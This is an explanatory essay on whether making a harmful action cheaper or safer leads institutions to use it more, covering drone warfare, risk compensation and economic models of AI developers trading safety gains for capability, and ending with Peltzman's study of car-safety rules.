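# Does Reducing the Cost of a Harmful Action Make Institutions Choose It More Often?

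## What does it mean to make a harmful action cheaper, and when does total harm rise?

When an action becomes cheaper or safer for the people who take it, they tend to take it more often. Economists, criminologists and road-safety researchers have each studied a version of this under a different name. It matters most when the action hurts others, because a tool that does less damage per use can still do more damage in total if people use it often enough. The question has come up with armed drones, police weapons that stop a suspect without killing, electronic tags used instead of prison, and now the safeguards (filters, monitors, safety training) that developers build into artificial intelligence systems.

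For example, a government can carry out an air strike with a piloted aircraft or with a drone. On 3 April 2026, five weeks into the American war with Iran, a shoulder-fired missile brought down a US Air Force F-15E, a two-seat strike fighter. Rescuing the two crew members took three days and put almost 100 American troops on Iranian soil, according to *Air Force colonel recounts 'Dude 44' rescue that put almost 100 troops* (Slayton, 2026). The rescuers lost an A-10 attack plane to enemy fire. They also destroyed two of their own transport planes, which had become stuck, and four of their helicopters, according to *US F-16 crashes near Iran* (Bickerton, 2026).

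By August the United States had lost at least 45 MQ-9 Reapers, its main armed drone, in the same war, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026). Losing a Reaper costs money, but the aircraft carries no crew, so none of those losses left anyone to rescue. Daniel Haulman of the Air Force Historical Research Agency, quoted in the magazine Providence (2016), summarized the military logic: "More willing to lose is more willing to use." The loss figures are consistent with that remark, but they cannot show that any particular strike would have been called off if it had needed a pilot on board.

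The cost to the chooser is what the government itself stands to lose by ordering the strike: money, the lives of its own staff, legal exposure, political support. The harm per use is the damage to everyone affected, averaged across strikes. The two overlap, since a pilot's death counts in both, but most of the harm of a strike falls on people who have no say in it.

Removing the pilot from an aircraft clearly lowers the cost to the institution using it, but the effect on people on the ground is disputed. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Drones, counterfactuals, and equilibria* (2014) that commanders can risk flying an aircraft closer to its target when nobody is aboard, so drones may well kill fewer civilians than high-altitude bombers do. But a study by the research organisation CNA, summarised by the legal site Just Security, found that drone engagements in Afghanistan in 2010–11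 were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than engagements by piloted aircraft. CNA attributed this to failures in the targeting process rather than to the aircraft.

Zenko and Wolf, in *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?*, estimate a multiple of roughly thirty for civilian deaths, but acknowledge that no wholly reliable data exist. An article on the site E-International Relations reports a multiple of more than 59 from another set of casualty counts, so the estimate depends heavily on which counts are used. Both figures also compare drones in covert campaigns with manned aircraft on conventional battlefields elsewhere, so some of the gap may come from the kind of target and the quality of the intelligence. The Afghan comparison is better because both kinds of aircraft were flying in the same war.

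Harm per use can also fall while the machine stays the same. *Double Standards* (2021) estimates that the American rule requiring "near certainty" before a drone strike in Pakistan saved 12 civilian lives a month, or about two per strike. The estimate comes from a sharp break in the casualty record, so it would also include the effects of anything else that changed at the same moment.

A change can therefore cut only the cost to the chooser, as drones did in Afghanistan if the CNA figure is right. It can cut only the harm per use, as the near-certainty rule did, or it can cut both. It can also cut neither and still raise use, if people believe it has made the action safer. The National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter on tobacco that draws on drugs, alcohol and cars, describes use as responding to perceived danger, which depends on what people have heard as well as on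 the actual danger.

### Four ways for use to grow

The ordinary price effect is the law of demand. Buyers take more of something when it costs them less, even if they are neither careless nor acting in bad faith. Ord applies this to war, arguing that a country that expects fewer dead soldiers and a smaller bill will, on average, enter more wars. In the National Academies' account of drugs and tobacco, use grows because new users start, users who would have quit continue, former users return, and each user consumes more. These patterns carry over easily to institutions.

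Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. The standard example is insurance. Wagner complains in *Geoengineering* that people misuse the term more often than not. The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps applied it to drones in a *New York Times* blog post, "The Moral Hazard of Drones", which Foreign Policy In Focus' *As Drones Grown More Precise, Their Targets Become Increasingly Vague* quotes. Strictly, though, a drone eliminates the pilot's risk instead of passing it to someone else, so a government that strikes more often for that reason is responding to a lower cost. Moral hazard arises because, once the crew is safe, nearly all of the remaining risk to life falls on civilians, whose deaths have little consequence for the government.

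Climate researchers have had the same dispute over whether solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, would tempt governments to cut emissions less. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, point out that often no higher authority is shielding anyone from the consequences, so "moral hazard" may be the wrong name. Jebari and colleagues would replace it with "risk-response feedback". The dispute is partly about wording, but it also affects the choice of remedy. Making the chooser liable directly addresses the problem if someone else bears the loss, but if the loss has simply shrunk, liability for what is left may change little.

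Risk compensation means acting less carefully, or more often, because protection has made the action safer. It is also called the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman, who looked for it among drivers. The economist David Henderson describes the reverse on Econlib. While driving at 65 to 70 miles an hour, Henderson let a seven-year-old daughter unbuckle to reach a book in the back, and slowed to 55 until she had it. If people take more care when they are less protected, they may take less when protection increases. Henderson regards the effect as a case of the law of demand, and the two are hard to tell apart when people respond by acting more often. When they respond by acting less carefully, harm per use goes back up but the number of uses stays the same. Kaag and Kreps conjectured that precise weapons let officials grow lax about whom they target in drone warfare. Zenko and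 Wolf blamed the civilian deaths they counted on the same fault, with accurate missiles fired at wrongly identified people.

Net-widening is a criminologist's term for the spread of a milder sanction to people who would otherwise have received none. Suppose a court gains the option of electronic tagging. The judge tags some defendants instead of sending them to prison, which leaves them better off, but also tags others who would previously have been sent home. The average sanction becomes milder while the number of people under sanction rises. A drone strike has the same structure when its target is someone whom no government would have sent a pilot or a raiding party to kill.

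### Who decides, who is at risk, who pays

A driver who speeds because the car feels safe endangers pedestrians, but also risks injury and pays for the repairs, so much of the loss falls on the person who chose the speed. In an institution, the people who decide, the people in danger and the people who pay are usually different. For example, a president orders a missile strike, a pilot or a villager is in danger, and taxpayers pay for the missile.

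There is good evidence that this separation changes decisions. In *No Kin In The Game*, McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2023) studied US congressional votes on conscription during the four twentieth-century wars in which the country drafted soldiers. They compared legislators who had draft-age sons with a control group of legislators who had daughters of the same age (Tufts Now, *How Personal Interest Sways Politicians' Votes*, 2024). Having a draft-age son lowered support for conscription by 7 to 11 percentage points, and support recovered once the son grew too old to serve.

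A child's sex is close to random, so party, region or temperament is unlikely to explain the gap. The votes were about the draft, not the decision to go to war, which limits how far the result generalizes. Even so, it suggests that the cost to an institution affects its choices mainly through the people who decide. A technology could prevent thousands of deaths in an army without changing policy, if those deaths never troubled the officials in charge. A small change that affects those officials personally may have a much larger effect.

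Ord applies similar reasoning to the draft, which gives politicians more reason to avoid war because their own children could be sent to fight. The argument also applies to ambulances and blood transfusions, which save soldiers but have probably led to somewhat more war by reducing the losses of the side that has them. Ord accepts that conclusion but adds that survivors with visible injuries may remind voters of a war for longer than the dead do, in which case better medicine could make war more politically damaging.

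### Uses times harm per use

The bookkeeping comes from drug policy. MacCoun (1996), in *Psychology of Harm Reduction*, distinguished policies that reduce the total quantity consumed from policies that reduce the average harm of each use, and both from policies that reduce total harm. In the later version that the National Academies cite, from MacCoun and Peter Reuter, total harm is harmfulness per use, times intensity per user, times the number of users. For an institution the last two collapse into the number of uses:

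total harm = number of uses × harm per use

If a new tool cuts harm per use by a fraction r and the number of uses grows by a factor g, total harm becomes g × (1 − r) times what it was. It rises only if g is greater than 1/(1 − r), the break-even factor. Uses need to grow by only about 11 per cent to offset a 10 per cent cut in harm per use, but they must double to offset a 50 per cent cut and grow tenfold to offset a 90 per cent cut.

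*Ethical considerations of e-cigarette use for tobacco harm reduction* gives the same formula as a curve for nicotine products. If a product killed all of its 100 users, a version that was 90 per cent less dangerous would kill as many people only if it had 1,000 users. For tobacco, a reduction that large is reassuring, because a habit that a fifth of adults already have cannot grow tenfold. Many institutional actions have no such limit. For example, an agency that reads files by hand can read a thousand times as many with software.

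Whether uses grow past the break-even factor depends on elasticity, which measures how strongly use responds to cost. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 1 per cent fall in cost raises use by about 0.5 per cent. If the elasticity is constant, uses grow by a factor of (old cost ÷ new cost) raised to the power of the elasticity.

Suppose a tool cuts the chooser's cost by 80 per cent and halves the harm per use, and the elasticity is 0.5. Cost falls to 0.2 of its old level, so the number of uses rises to about 2.24 times its old level (0.2 to the power of −0.5). Total harm is then 2.24 × 0.5 = 1.12 times what it was, a rise of 12 per cent.

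The offset is the share of the expected gain that is lost to changes in behaviour. The tool was expected to cut the total from 100 to 50, but the total ended at 112. Changes in behaviour therefore added 62 points, an offset of 124 per cent of the expected 50-point gain. An offset above 100 per cent is called a backfire.

How high must the elasticity be before a backfire occurs? With the chooser's cost down by 80 per cent, the thresholds are these:

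| Cut in harm per use | Factor by which uses must grow | Elasticity above which total harm rises |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| 50 per cent | 2 | 0.43 |
| 80 per cent | 5 | 1.00 |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 1.43 |

The row for 80 per cent illustrates a general rule that when harm per use falls in the same proportion as the chooser's cost, total harm rises only if the elasticity is above one. Similarly, Henderson notes that shoppers buy more when a price falls but spend more in total only if demand is elastic. The dangerous tools are those that greatly lower the chooser's cost but only slightly lower the harm to others, because then even a weak response to the lower cost is enough to raise total harm.

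Some real elasticities are this size. The R Street Institute (2024), an American think tank, cites an estimate of 0.45 for cigarettes, without the minus sign that economists attach. With that figure, total harm in the example still rises by 3 per cent. Ord says that elasticities typically lie between zero and one, but in 2014 he was still asking what the figure for going to war might be.

The worked example rests on two weak assumptions. The first is that elasticity is constant. Multiplying 80 per cent by 0.5 would give a 40 per cent rise in use and a 30 per cent fall in total harm. That shortcut is exact only for tiny changes, but the compounding version assumes that a government goes on responding just as strongly when strikes are already cheap. If it runs short of targets it cares about, the answer may be closer to the shortcut's. The second assumption is that the cost falls by 80 per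 cent. Risk to crews is only one part of the cost to the chooser, along with money, legal exposure and diplomatic trouble. If it made up half of what held a government back, removing it would halve the cost. Use would then rise by 41 per cent, and total harm would fall by 29 per cent.

### Replaced and added uses

The same calculation is easier to check against real events if we split the new uses into two groups. Replaced uses stand in for an older action that would have happened anyway, and added uses would not have happened without the new tool. In the worked example, each of the 100 piloted strikes does one unit of harm and each drone strike does half a unit. Of the 224 drone strikes, 100 are replaced uses, which reduce harm by 50 units, and 124 are added uses, which increase it by 62. Total harm therefore rises by 12 units, or 12 per cent.

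In general, total harm rises when

added uses ÷ replaced uses > (old harm − new harm) ÷ new harm

where both harms are per use. For a tool that halves harm, more than one added use per replaced use is too many. For a tool that cuts harm by 90 per cent the limit is nine, and for a 10 per cent cut it is one added use for every nine replaced.

This form also works for partial replacement, which a simple count of uses can hide. Suppose drones replace only 20 of the 100 piloted strikes, saving 10 units of harm. Adding 21 drone strikes would more than cancel that saving, so total harm would rise even though total strikes had grown by only 21 per cent, far short of doubling.

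The old harm depends on what the tool replaces, and Ord insists that this has no single answer. A drone may replace a bomber, or soldiers and police who go in on foot and can see whom they are dealing with. Suppose that 60 of 100 replaced missions were bombing runs at one unit of harm each, and 40 were ground raids at 0.3. If each drone strike does 0.5 units, the switch cuts harm by 30 units on the bombing runs and raises it by 8 on the raids. Total harm then rises only if drones lead to more than 44 added strikes, compared with 100 if every replaced mission had been a bombing run. Ord supposed that ground troops would be better at sparing civilians, but cites figures for Pakistan in 2004–10 that suggest otherwise. Drones killed 17 intended targets per civilian killed, compared with 4 for Pakistani special forces and 3 for the army.

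An added use may also do more or less harm than a replaced one. If a government had been holding back from some strikes because the intelligence was weak, those are the ones it will add when strikes become easier to carry out. They will probably kill the wrong person more often, so it will take fewer of them to raise total harm.

Using a harmful action more often is not always worse. Ord gives the example of intervening in Rwanda to stop the genocide, where a lower cost of going to war might have saved a great many people. Whatever lowers the cost can also be a benefit in itself, as when fewer soldiers die. Henderson once made a similar point to Peltzman about cars, arguing that driving faster has value because it saves time.

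The arithmetic can account for this by subtracting the harm each added use prevents from the harm it causes. Replaced uses need no adjustment if the old action would have prevented the same amount. In the worked example, if each of the 124 added strikes prevents 0.1 units of harm elsewhere, a fifth of what it causes, the added strikes do 49.6 units of net harm against 50 saved, and total harm no longer rises. Because such a small amount of prevented harm can change the result, it needs to be estimated carefully, but in practice the estimate often comes from the government that ordered the strikes.

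## When would a rational decision-maker use up a safety gain?

The calculation of total harm took the elasticity as given. Explaining what determines it, and when it should be large, requires a model of the choice itself. In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell modeled a single AI developer deciding how far to push a dangerous technology. The developer is rational, well informed and stands to lose everything in a disaster, but safety research can still lead it to make the disaster more likely.

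### One developer, one choice

Let S stand for the safety work that people outside the company have already done. Let C stand for capability, which covers both how powerful the system is and how widely the developer deploys it. The developer sees S and then picks C. The system either causes a catastrophe or does not, and the chance that it does not is

survival = e^(−C/S)

where e is about 2.718. At C = 0 nobody is in danger. More capability lowers the chance of survival, and more safety work raises it at any given level of capability. Since only the ratio matters, doubling S lets the developer double C at exactly the same risk.

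If all goes well the developer's payoff is C + k, and a catastrophe counts as zero. Trammell measures capability by its worth to the developer, so each extra unit of C adds one unit of payoff by definition. The constant k is the payoff from having no such technology at all. In other words, it records how much better life without the technology is than the disaster. The developer therefore maximises

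expected payoff = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Each small addition to C raises the payoff at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. It pays to keep going until the two rates are equal, which happens when C + k = S. The best choice is

C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, even the first step is too risky and C stays at zero. Putting the best choice back into the survival formula gives

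survival = e^(−(1 − k/S))

When k = 1 and S = 1, the developer builds nothing and survival is certain. With S = 2 it chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is 0.61. With S = 4 it chooses C = 3, and the chance is 0.47. Further safety work keeps lowering the chance of survival towards 0.37.

Suppose safety work doubles from 2 to 4. If the developer left C at 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 39 to 22 per cent. But the developer raises C, and the chance rises to 53 per cent. This response adds 31 points to the risk, against an expected reduction of 17, so the offset is about 178 per cent. The developer has not made a mistake, because its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89 as it gains much more when nothing goes wrong.

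The outcome depends on the sign of k. If k = 0, meaning the developer thinks life without AI is no better than the catastrophe, survival is 0.37 whatever the value of S, and the offset is 100 per cent. If k is negative, some of the gain remains. With k = −1, doubling S from 2 to 4 raises survival from 0.22 to 0.29. Survival would have reached 0.47 if C had stayed the same, so the offset is about 75 per cent. If k is positive, safety work backfires, and most people would put k well above zero.

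When S doubles, doubling C would break even, but the developer in the example triples it. In general, the elasticity of C with respect to S is S/(S − k), which is above one whenever k is positive and the developer builds anything.

### Safety work as a discount on capability

Trammell explains the result with a shopper who buys carrots, which stand for capability, and potatoes, which stand for survival. If a better way of growing carrots makes them cheaper, the shopper buys more carrots, but the effect on potatoes depends on the shopper's tastes. Someone who sees the two as interchangeable gives up potatoes for carrots. Someone who wants them in a fixed ratio spends part of the saving on more potatoes. In between, someone who always spends the same share of the budget on each buys more carrots and the same number of potatoes as before.

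A developer with k = 0 is like that last shopper, because it values neither survival nor capability without the other. When k is positive, survival has value of its own, so the developer can more easily trade one for the other. It can then accept a lower chance of survival in exchange for more capability when capability gains carry less risk.

Safety work reduces the chance of survival that a developer gives up to gain capability. Survival is already certain at C = 0, so the benefit appears only as capability grows. Over some of the range, safety work could instead reduce the capability that the developer gives up to gain a better chance of survival. This would happen if it made a middling system that the developer was going to release anyway much safer but did little for the powerful system the developer was holding back.

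Trammell's examples come from outside AI. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes did, almost nobody would fly and fewer planes would crash than do now. Early safety improvements therefore raised the number of accidents by making flying worth the risk. Heroin is at the same early stage. It kills fewer people than alcohol, apparently because its danger keeps most people away. Trammell guesses that a version only as harmful as alcohol would eventually become more popular than alcohol and kill more people. This guess can't be tested, and the law and stigma also limit heroin use, so use would rise less if they stayed in place.

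### What happens when there is a ceiling

After the early years of flight, safety work greatly reduced the number of crashes per flight, and airlines did not respond by flying recklessly. They had little to gain by it, since ignoring safety altogether would have made tickets only slightly cheaper and flights a few minutes shorter.

The basic model lets the payoff grow without limit. Suppose instead that C cannot go above 3, because more capability would cost more than it brought in. With k = 1, the developer still picks C = S − 1 until S reaches 4, and further increases in S then leave C at 3.

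| Safety work S | Capability, no ceiling | Survival, no ceiling | Capability, ceiling of 3 | Survival, ceiling of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |

As safety work increases, survival falls and then recovers. Safety work has to triple, from 2 to 6, to bring survival back to where it was. The sharp corner at S = 4 is artificial, since a real developer would probably keep responding a little near the ceiling, but the U shape does not depend on that corner.

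The same safety research can therefore help or harm, depending on how much the danger is holding the developer back when the research arrives. A developer already doing almost everything it would do if there were no danger will keep the safety gain, but one that is holding back a lot out of fear will use up the gain by doing more.

### How much depends on the assumptions

One critic of the model objected that some useful applications of AI pose no threat of catastrophe, whereas e^(−C/S) starts falling as soon as C rises above 0. Trammell answered that C = 0 can mean the highest level that is still perfectly safe. The shape of the curve does affect the size of the result, and nobody knows which curve describes advanced AI. If survival = 1 − C²/S, which is flat at first and then steepens, the backfire is small. With k = 1, the developer picks C = 1 when S = 5 and C = 2 when S = 16, and survival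 falls from 0.80 to 0.75. The drop is larger with survival = S/(S + C), because the developer builds nothing until S passes k and then goes straight to the ceiling. With k = 1 and a ceiling of 3, the chance of survival drops abruptly from 1 to about 0.25, then starts to recover as S keeps rising.

The order of moves also matters. In the model, the developer chooses C after the outsiders have done their work, so it can respond in full. If it had fixed C first, all of that work would lower the risk. Real decisions fall somewhere in between, because a company needs time to notice that a system has become safer and to build something that takes advantage of it. Until then, the work does lower the risk. Looking for compensation too soon can therefore be misleading, since a safety paper that changed nobody's release plans in its first month may still change them in its third year.

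Developers can also misjudge how safe their systems are. Suppose a developer acts as though twice as much safety work had been done. It picks C = 2S − k, so with k = 1 and S = 2 survival is 0.22 instead of 0.61. The error lowers survival at every S, but more safety work still moves survival in the same direction as before. A mistake about how much further work achieves can change that direction, and safety work is least likely to backfire when developers underestimate this benefit. Suppose the developer believes that quadrupling S makes a system only twice as safe. Then, as S goes from 4 to 16, survival rises from 0.78 to 0.83, whereas with correct beliefs it would have fallen from 0.47 to 0.39.

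The strongest practical objection is that developers are already going as fast as they can, so safety work would reduce risk without speeding them up. A commenter made this point to Trammell in 2024 and added that much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes the most optimistic developer less likely to press ahead alone. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time but expected more as systems grew more powerful and the stakes rose on both sides.

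Talk of restraint has increased. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing development so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of other American AI firms voiced support. These statements don't show whether the companies are actually slowing down. But a company that would like to slow down for safety could use a safety gain to go faster than it otherwise would.

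There is also a dispute about whether the developer's response is bad. Another critic thought that AI companies and safety researchers mostly disagree about the facts, and doubted that their preferences differ much. If so, a company that accepts more risk for a more valuable technology may be making the trade that an informed outsider would make. Trammell thought the preferences did differ, since people who care mainly about the next few decades will accept more risk than people who care about all future generations. The model cannot settle whether the response is bad, because it gives only the probability of survival, and a reader who also cares about the benefits of AI will not judge a policy by that alone.

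### Adding rivals

A company with rivals has a reason to take risks that Trammell's lone developer lacks, since going slightly faster may decide who wins. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would back a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis said yes and Amodei agreed, but Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

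Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built this into the safety-performance tradeoff model (2022). Modeling Cooperation, a research group that turned the model into an interactive web tool, introduces it with a hypothetical in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems, meaning to make them act on human values, and share it with everyone. The group then asks why the systems on the market could still be as risky as ever several years later.

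At any given level of safety, there is a limit to how well a company's product can perform. A safety breakthrough raises that limit, so the company can become safer at the same performance or improve performance at the same risk. Better performance helps it beat its rivals, so if one company uses some of the gain this way, the others fall behind unless they do the same. Each company keeps trading safety for performance until the added risk would hurt it as much as the added chance of winning would help it, and by then the whole safety gain may be gone.

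The performance boundary, the point beyond which further performance is prohibitively expensive, limits this process in the same way as the ceiling on C. Companies at the boundary cannot turn safety into performance, so safety improvements always reduce risk. For companies well short of it, small improvements may not reduce risk at all until alignment becomes cheap enough for every company to reach the boundary. Modeling Cooperation points out that safety research may therefore do the most good in an industry that does not care about safety, because that industry is already at its boundary.

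Modeling Cooperation is less pessimistic than Trammell about outright backfire, calling it "highly unlikely to apply in practice". In the tradeoff model, total risk rises only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and one particular formula decides who wins the race. Trammell's survival formula has the first condition built in, because extra S makes every level of C safer in the same proportion. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how broadly safety research applies. A filter tuned to one model's failures may be useless on the next model, and would then give a company little reason to build that model sooner. A general method for controlling powerful systems would give it a strong reason. The tradeoff model also leaves out the possibility that safety research leads to new capabilities and moves the boundary itself, which would bring back some compensation even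 in that model.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts a number on the offset in a realistic race, which neither earlier model does. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making their models more capable. The company that finishes first has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. In the starting scenario, all three devote half their computing power to making their models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

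Gan then makes safety research a quarter more productive. If the companies kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. Instead, they raise their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, and the chance falls only to 66 per cent. Across the range of improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26 to 34 per cent of the gain. If all three companies were bound by a common speed limit set for their joint benefit, they would also go faster after the improvement, though the risk would still fall, from 5.8 to 4.9 per cent. So rivalry is not the only cause of compensation, as Trammell had already shown with a lone developer.

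The 75 per cent figure is a judgement taken from a published scenario, and Gan chose the strength of the competition so that companies would race at the assumed speed. The offset is therefore only an illustration. It still shows that a fierce race need not use up the whole safety gain, because companies that already put half their computing power into research have less room to respond than companies that put in little.

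Reducing the risk of disaster can also lead competing companies to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two companies that each choose a speed between 0 and 1, while a safety threshold, representing what safety research can handle, advances at a fixed speed g. Disaster can strike only when at least one company is ahead of the threshold, and the rate at which it then strikes is the hazard. A company's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, the hazard is the same however far ahead the leader is. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), two companies that start together on the threshold cannot both keep pace with it for good, because either would gain by racing. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is stable and an all-out race is not. In between, either can happen.

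With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 1.2, the companies keep to the threshold and run no risk. If a safety advance cuts the hazard by two-thirds, to 0.4, racing becomes the better choice. If both companies then race, the chance of disaster within five units of time rises from zero to about 86 per cent. But if they had been racing from the start, they would already have been at top speed and would have kept the whole benefit of the lower hazard.

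Faster safety research has the opposite effect. If it raises g from 0.5 to 0.9 while the hazard stays at 0.4, the cutoffs drop to 0.1 and 0.2, and keeping pace becomes stable again. A company then gains little by racing ahead of the threshold, because it could go almost as fast safely. On this account, research that helps safety keep up with capability is more valuable than research that makes outrunning safety less dangerous.

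### Cheaper computing, weak rules and more competitors

Changes in the price of computing power, the main input to modern AI, can also lead companies to take different risks. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study this effect in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, companies split the computing power they buy between performance and safety. Performance determines their chance of winning, and safety determines the chance of avoiding a disaster that hurts everyone.

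The result depends on α, which now measures how quickly safety improves with the computing power used for it, β, which measures the same for performance, and θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a company doubled the computing power it used for both, the odds of avoiding disaster would be multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the odds would fall by 29 per cent if θ were 2 and rise by 19 per cent if θ were 0.5. When companies are identical, cheaper computing therefore makes the world less safe if θ is greater than α/β, and safer if θ is smaller. A θ smaller than α/β is plausible for products that sell only if they are safe, such as self-driving cars.

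A small subsidy to a single company can reduce safety, because it intensifies the race. A large enough subsidy can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because it puts the company so far ahead that it can spend on safety without losing its lead. This second result assumes that the prize has a fixed size. If better performance also made the prize bigger, the leader would have a reason to keep pushing for performance. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the paper, concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that discounts for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work better.

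In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari model another way regulation can go wrong. One company builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Both contribute to the safety of the final product and share the revenue. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them.

A simplified version, using their formulas with a fixed and even revenue split, shows how a minimum safety requirement can lower safety. Suppose each unit of safety in the final product earns each company 1, and each pays half the square of the safety it adds. Without a minimum, each adds 1 unit, so the product's safety is 2 and each earns 1.5. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with safety of at least 1.6. The original product already exceeds this, but the builder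 now earns more by adding nothing, since the specialist must make up the difference and the builder collects 1.6 instead of 1.5. Safety falls from 2 to 1.6, and the specialist's profit falls to 0.32. If the builder also had to supply at least 1 unit, the specialist would add its usual 1 and safety would stay at 2.

Laufer and colleagues found the same pattern in a fuller example with three specialists. A minimum of 1.2 on the specialists alone made the product less safe in two of the three fields. Adding a minimum of 0.8 for the builder removed the effect. The builder cuts its own safety work because someone else must now do it. This is not risk compensation, because nobody in the game takes more risk in response to a safer product. Trammell's developer could also cut its own safety work if it had a safety budget, in addition to any rise in C.

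The number of competitors also matters. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total is split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and disaster becomes more likely if the technology arrives. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained why to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026): "Because other firms are racing." A company that dropped out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it might as well try for the prize.

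Extra resources always speed up the race. In a market with few companies, they can also make the outcome safer, because each company has enough to spend on both speed and safety, but once the market passes the critical size, they make it more dangerous. Crowding also raises the risk in Gan's model, even though every new company brings its own computing power. The chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two companies, 75 per cent with three, and 81 per cent with four or five.

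The two models differ on how much one company can slow its rivals by slowing down itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one company credibly promises to go more slowly, its rivals slow down too. In Gan's main case, a small slowdown by one company does not change its rivals' speed, and a large one slows them only partly. This matters for safety gains because a company that tries to keep a gain instead of using it to go faster is making this kind of promise.

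### Do companies really weigh risk this way?

All of these models assume that companies notice a change in risk and adjust to it. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, gives reasons to doubt that they always do. Redwood expects companies to trade safety efficiently against usefulness when they share safety researchers' concerns but face pressure from competitors. A company that acts to satisfy regulators, outside assessors or worried staff will choose whatever satisfies them, which may have little to do with how much safer the system becomes. Such a company could use up an apparent safety gain that is not real, or ignore a real one.

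*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers similar evidence. Players' unsafe choices depended on the state of the competition, not on the level of risk or their own attitudes to risk. If companies behaved like that, they would take more chances when the race became closer, but not simply because the technology became safer, so the offset would be small. However, players in a laboratory game do not face ruin and may be less attentive to risk than a board of directors would be.

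The theories in the table below predict offsets of different sizes, but for most of them the thing to check is whether fear of disaster is currently holding the decision-maker back. The last three rows cover cheaper computing, a new rule and extra resources rather than a direct safety gain, so they show only whether risk falls or rises.

| Model | Risk falls (offset below 100 per cent) | Risk unchanged (offset of 100 per cent) | Risk rises (backfire) |
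|---|---|---|---|
| Trammell, one developer | Capability already at its ceiling, or k negative | k = 0, capability below its ceiling | k positive, capability far below its ceiling |
| Safety-performance tradeoff (Modeling Cooperation) | Companies at the performance boundary | Possible when companies are well short of the boundary | Only if the gain works at every level of performance and the contest takes one particular form |
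| Gan, three racing companies | Offset of 26 to 34 per cent for more productive safety research | Not found | Not found |
| Fudenberg and Koh, lower hazard | Companies already racing at top speed | Companies keep pace with safety before and after, at no risk | Hazard drops from above the upper cutoff to below the lower one |
| Jensen and colleagues, cheaper computing | θ below α/β | θ equal to α/β | θ above α/β |
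| Laufer and colleagues, minimum standards | Suitable minimums for both builder and specialist | Minimum too low to change anyone's choice | Weak minimum for the specialist alone |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources for each company | Fewer companies than the critical number | Exactly the critical number | More companies than the critical number |

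## Did safer cars lead to more dangerous driving?

Most of the models in the previous section depend on whether fear of disaster is holding the decision-maker back. Road safety is the best place to check how people respond when that fear eases, because American manufacturers have been adding safety devices to cars for sixty years and officials have recorded road deaths throughout. The most famous and most extreme result is Sam Peltzman's 1975 conclusion that the first federal rules for safer cars had not reduced road deaths at all.

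### Peltzman's prediction

According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023), in the mid to late 1960s the US government required manufacturers to fit seat belts for every occupant, a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash, a windshield that resists penetration, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without such devices, so the rules should have cut deaths by about a sixth.

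Peltzman compared the actual death rate from 1966 to 1972 with the rate he would have expected without the safety rules. He predicted that rate with an equation fitted to the years from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, speed, alcohol and the share of young drivers. If the rules worked, actual deaths should have been lower than predicted. In Peltzman and Strong's interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalls that the research assistant who did the estimating could not find any benefit.

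Peltzman's explanation was that drivers choose how hard to drive. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, an online economics text, reproduces the passage that introduces "driving intensity", meaning things such as speed and thrills that a driver can have only by giving up some safety. In a better-protected car, each increase in speed reduces the driver's safety by less, so the driver goes faster. Crashes become more frequent but less deadly for the people inside. Pedestrians don't get the added protection, so they are worse off.

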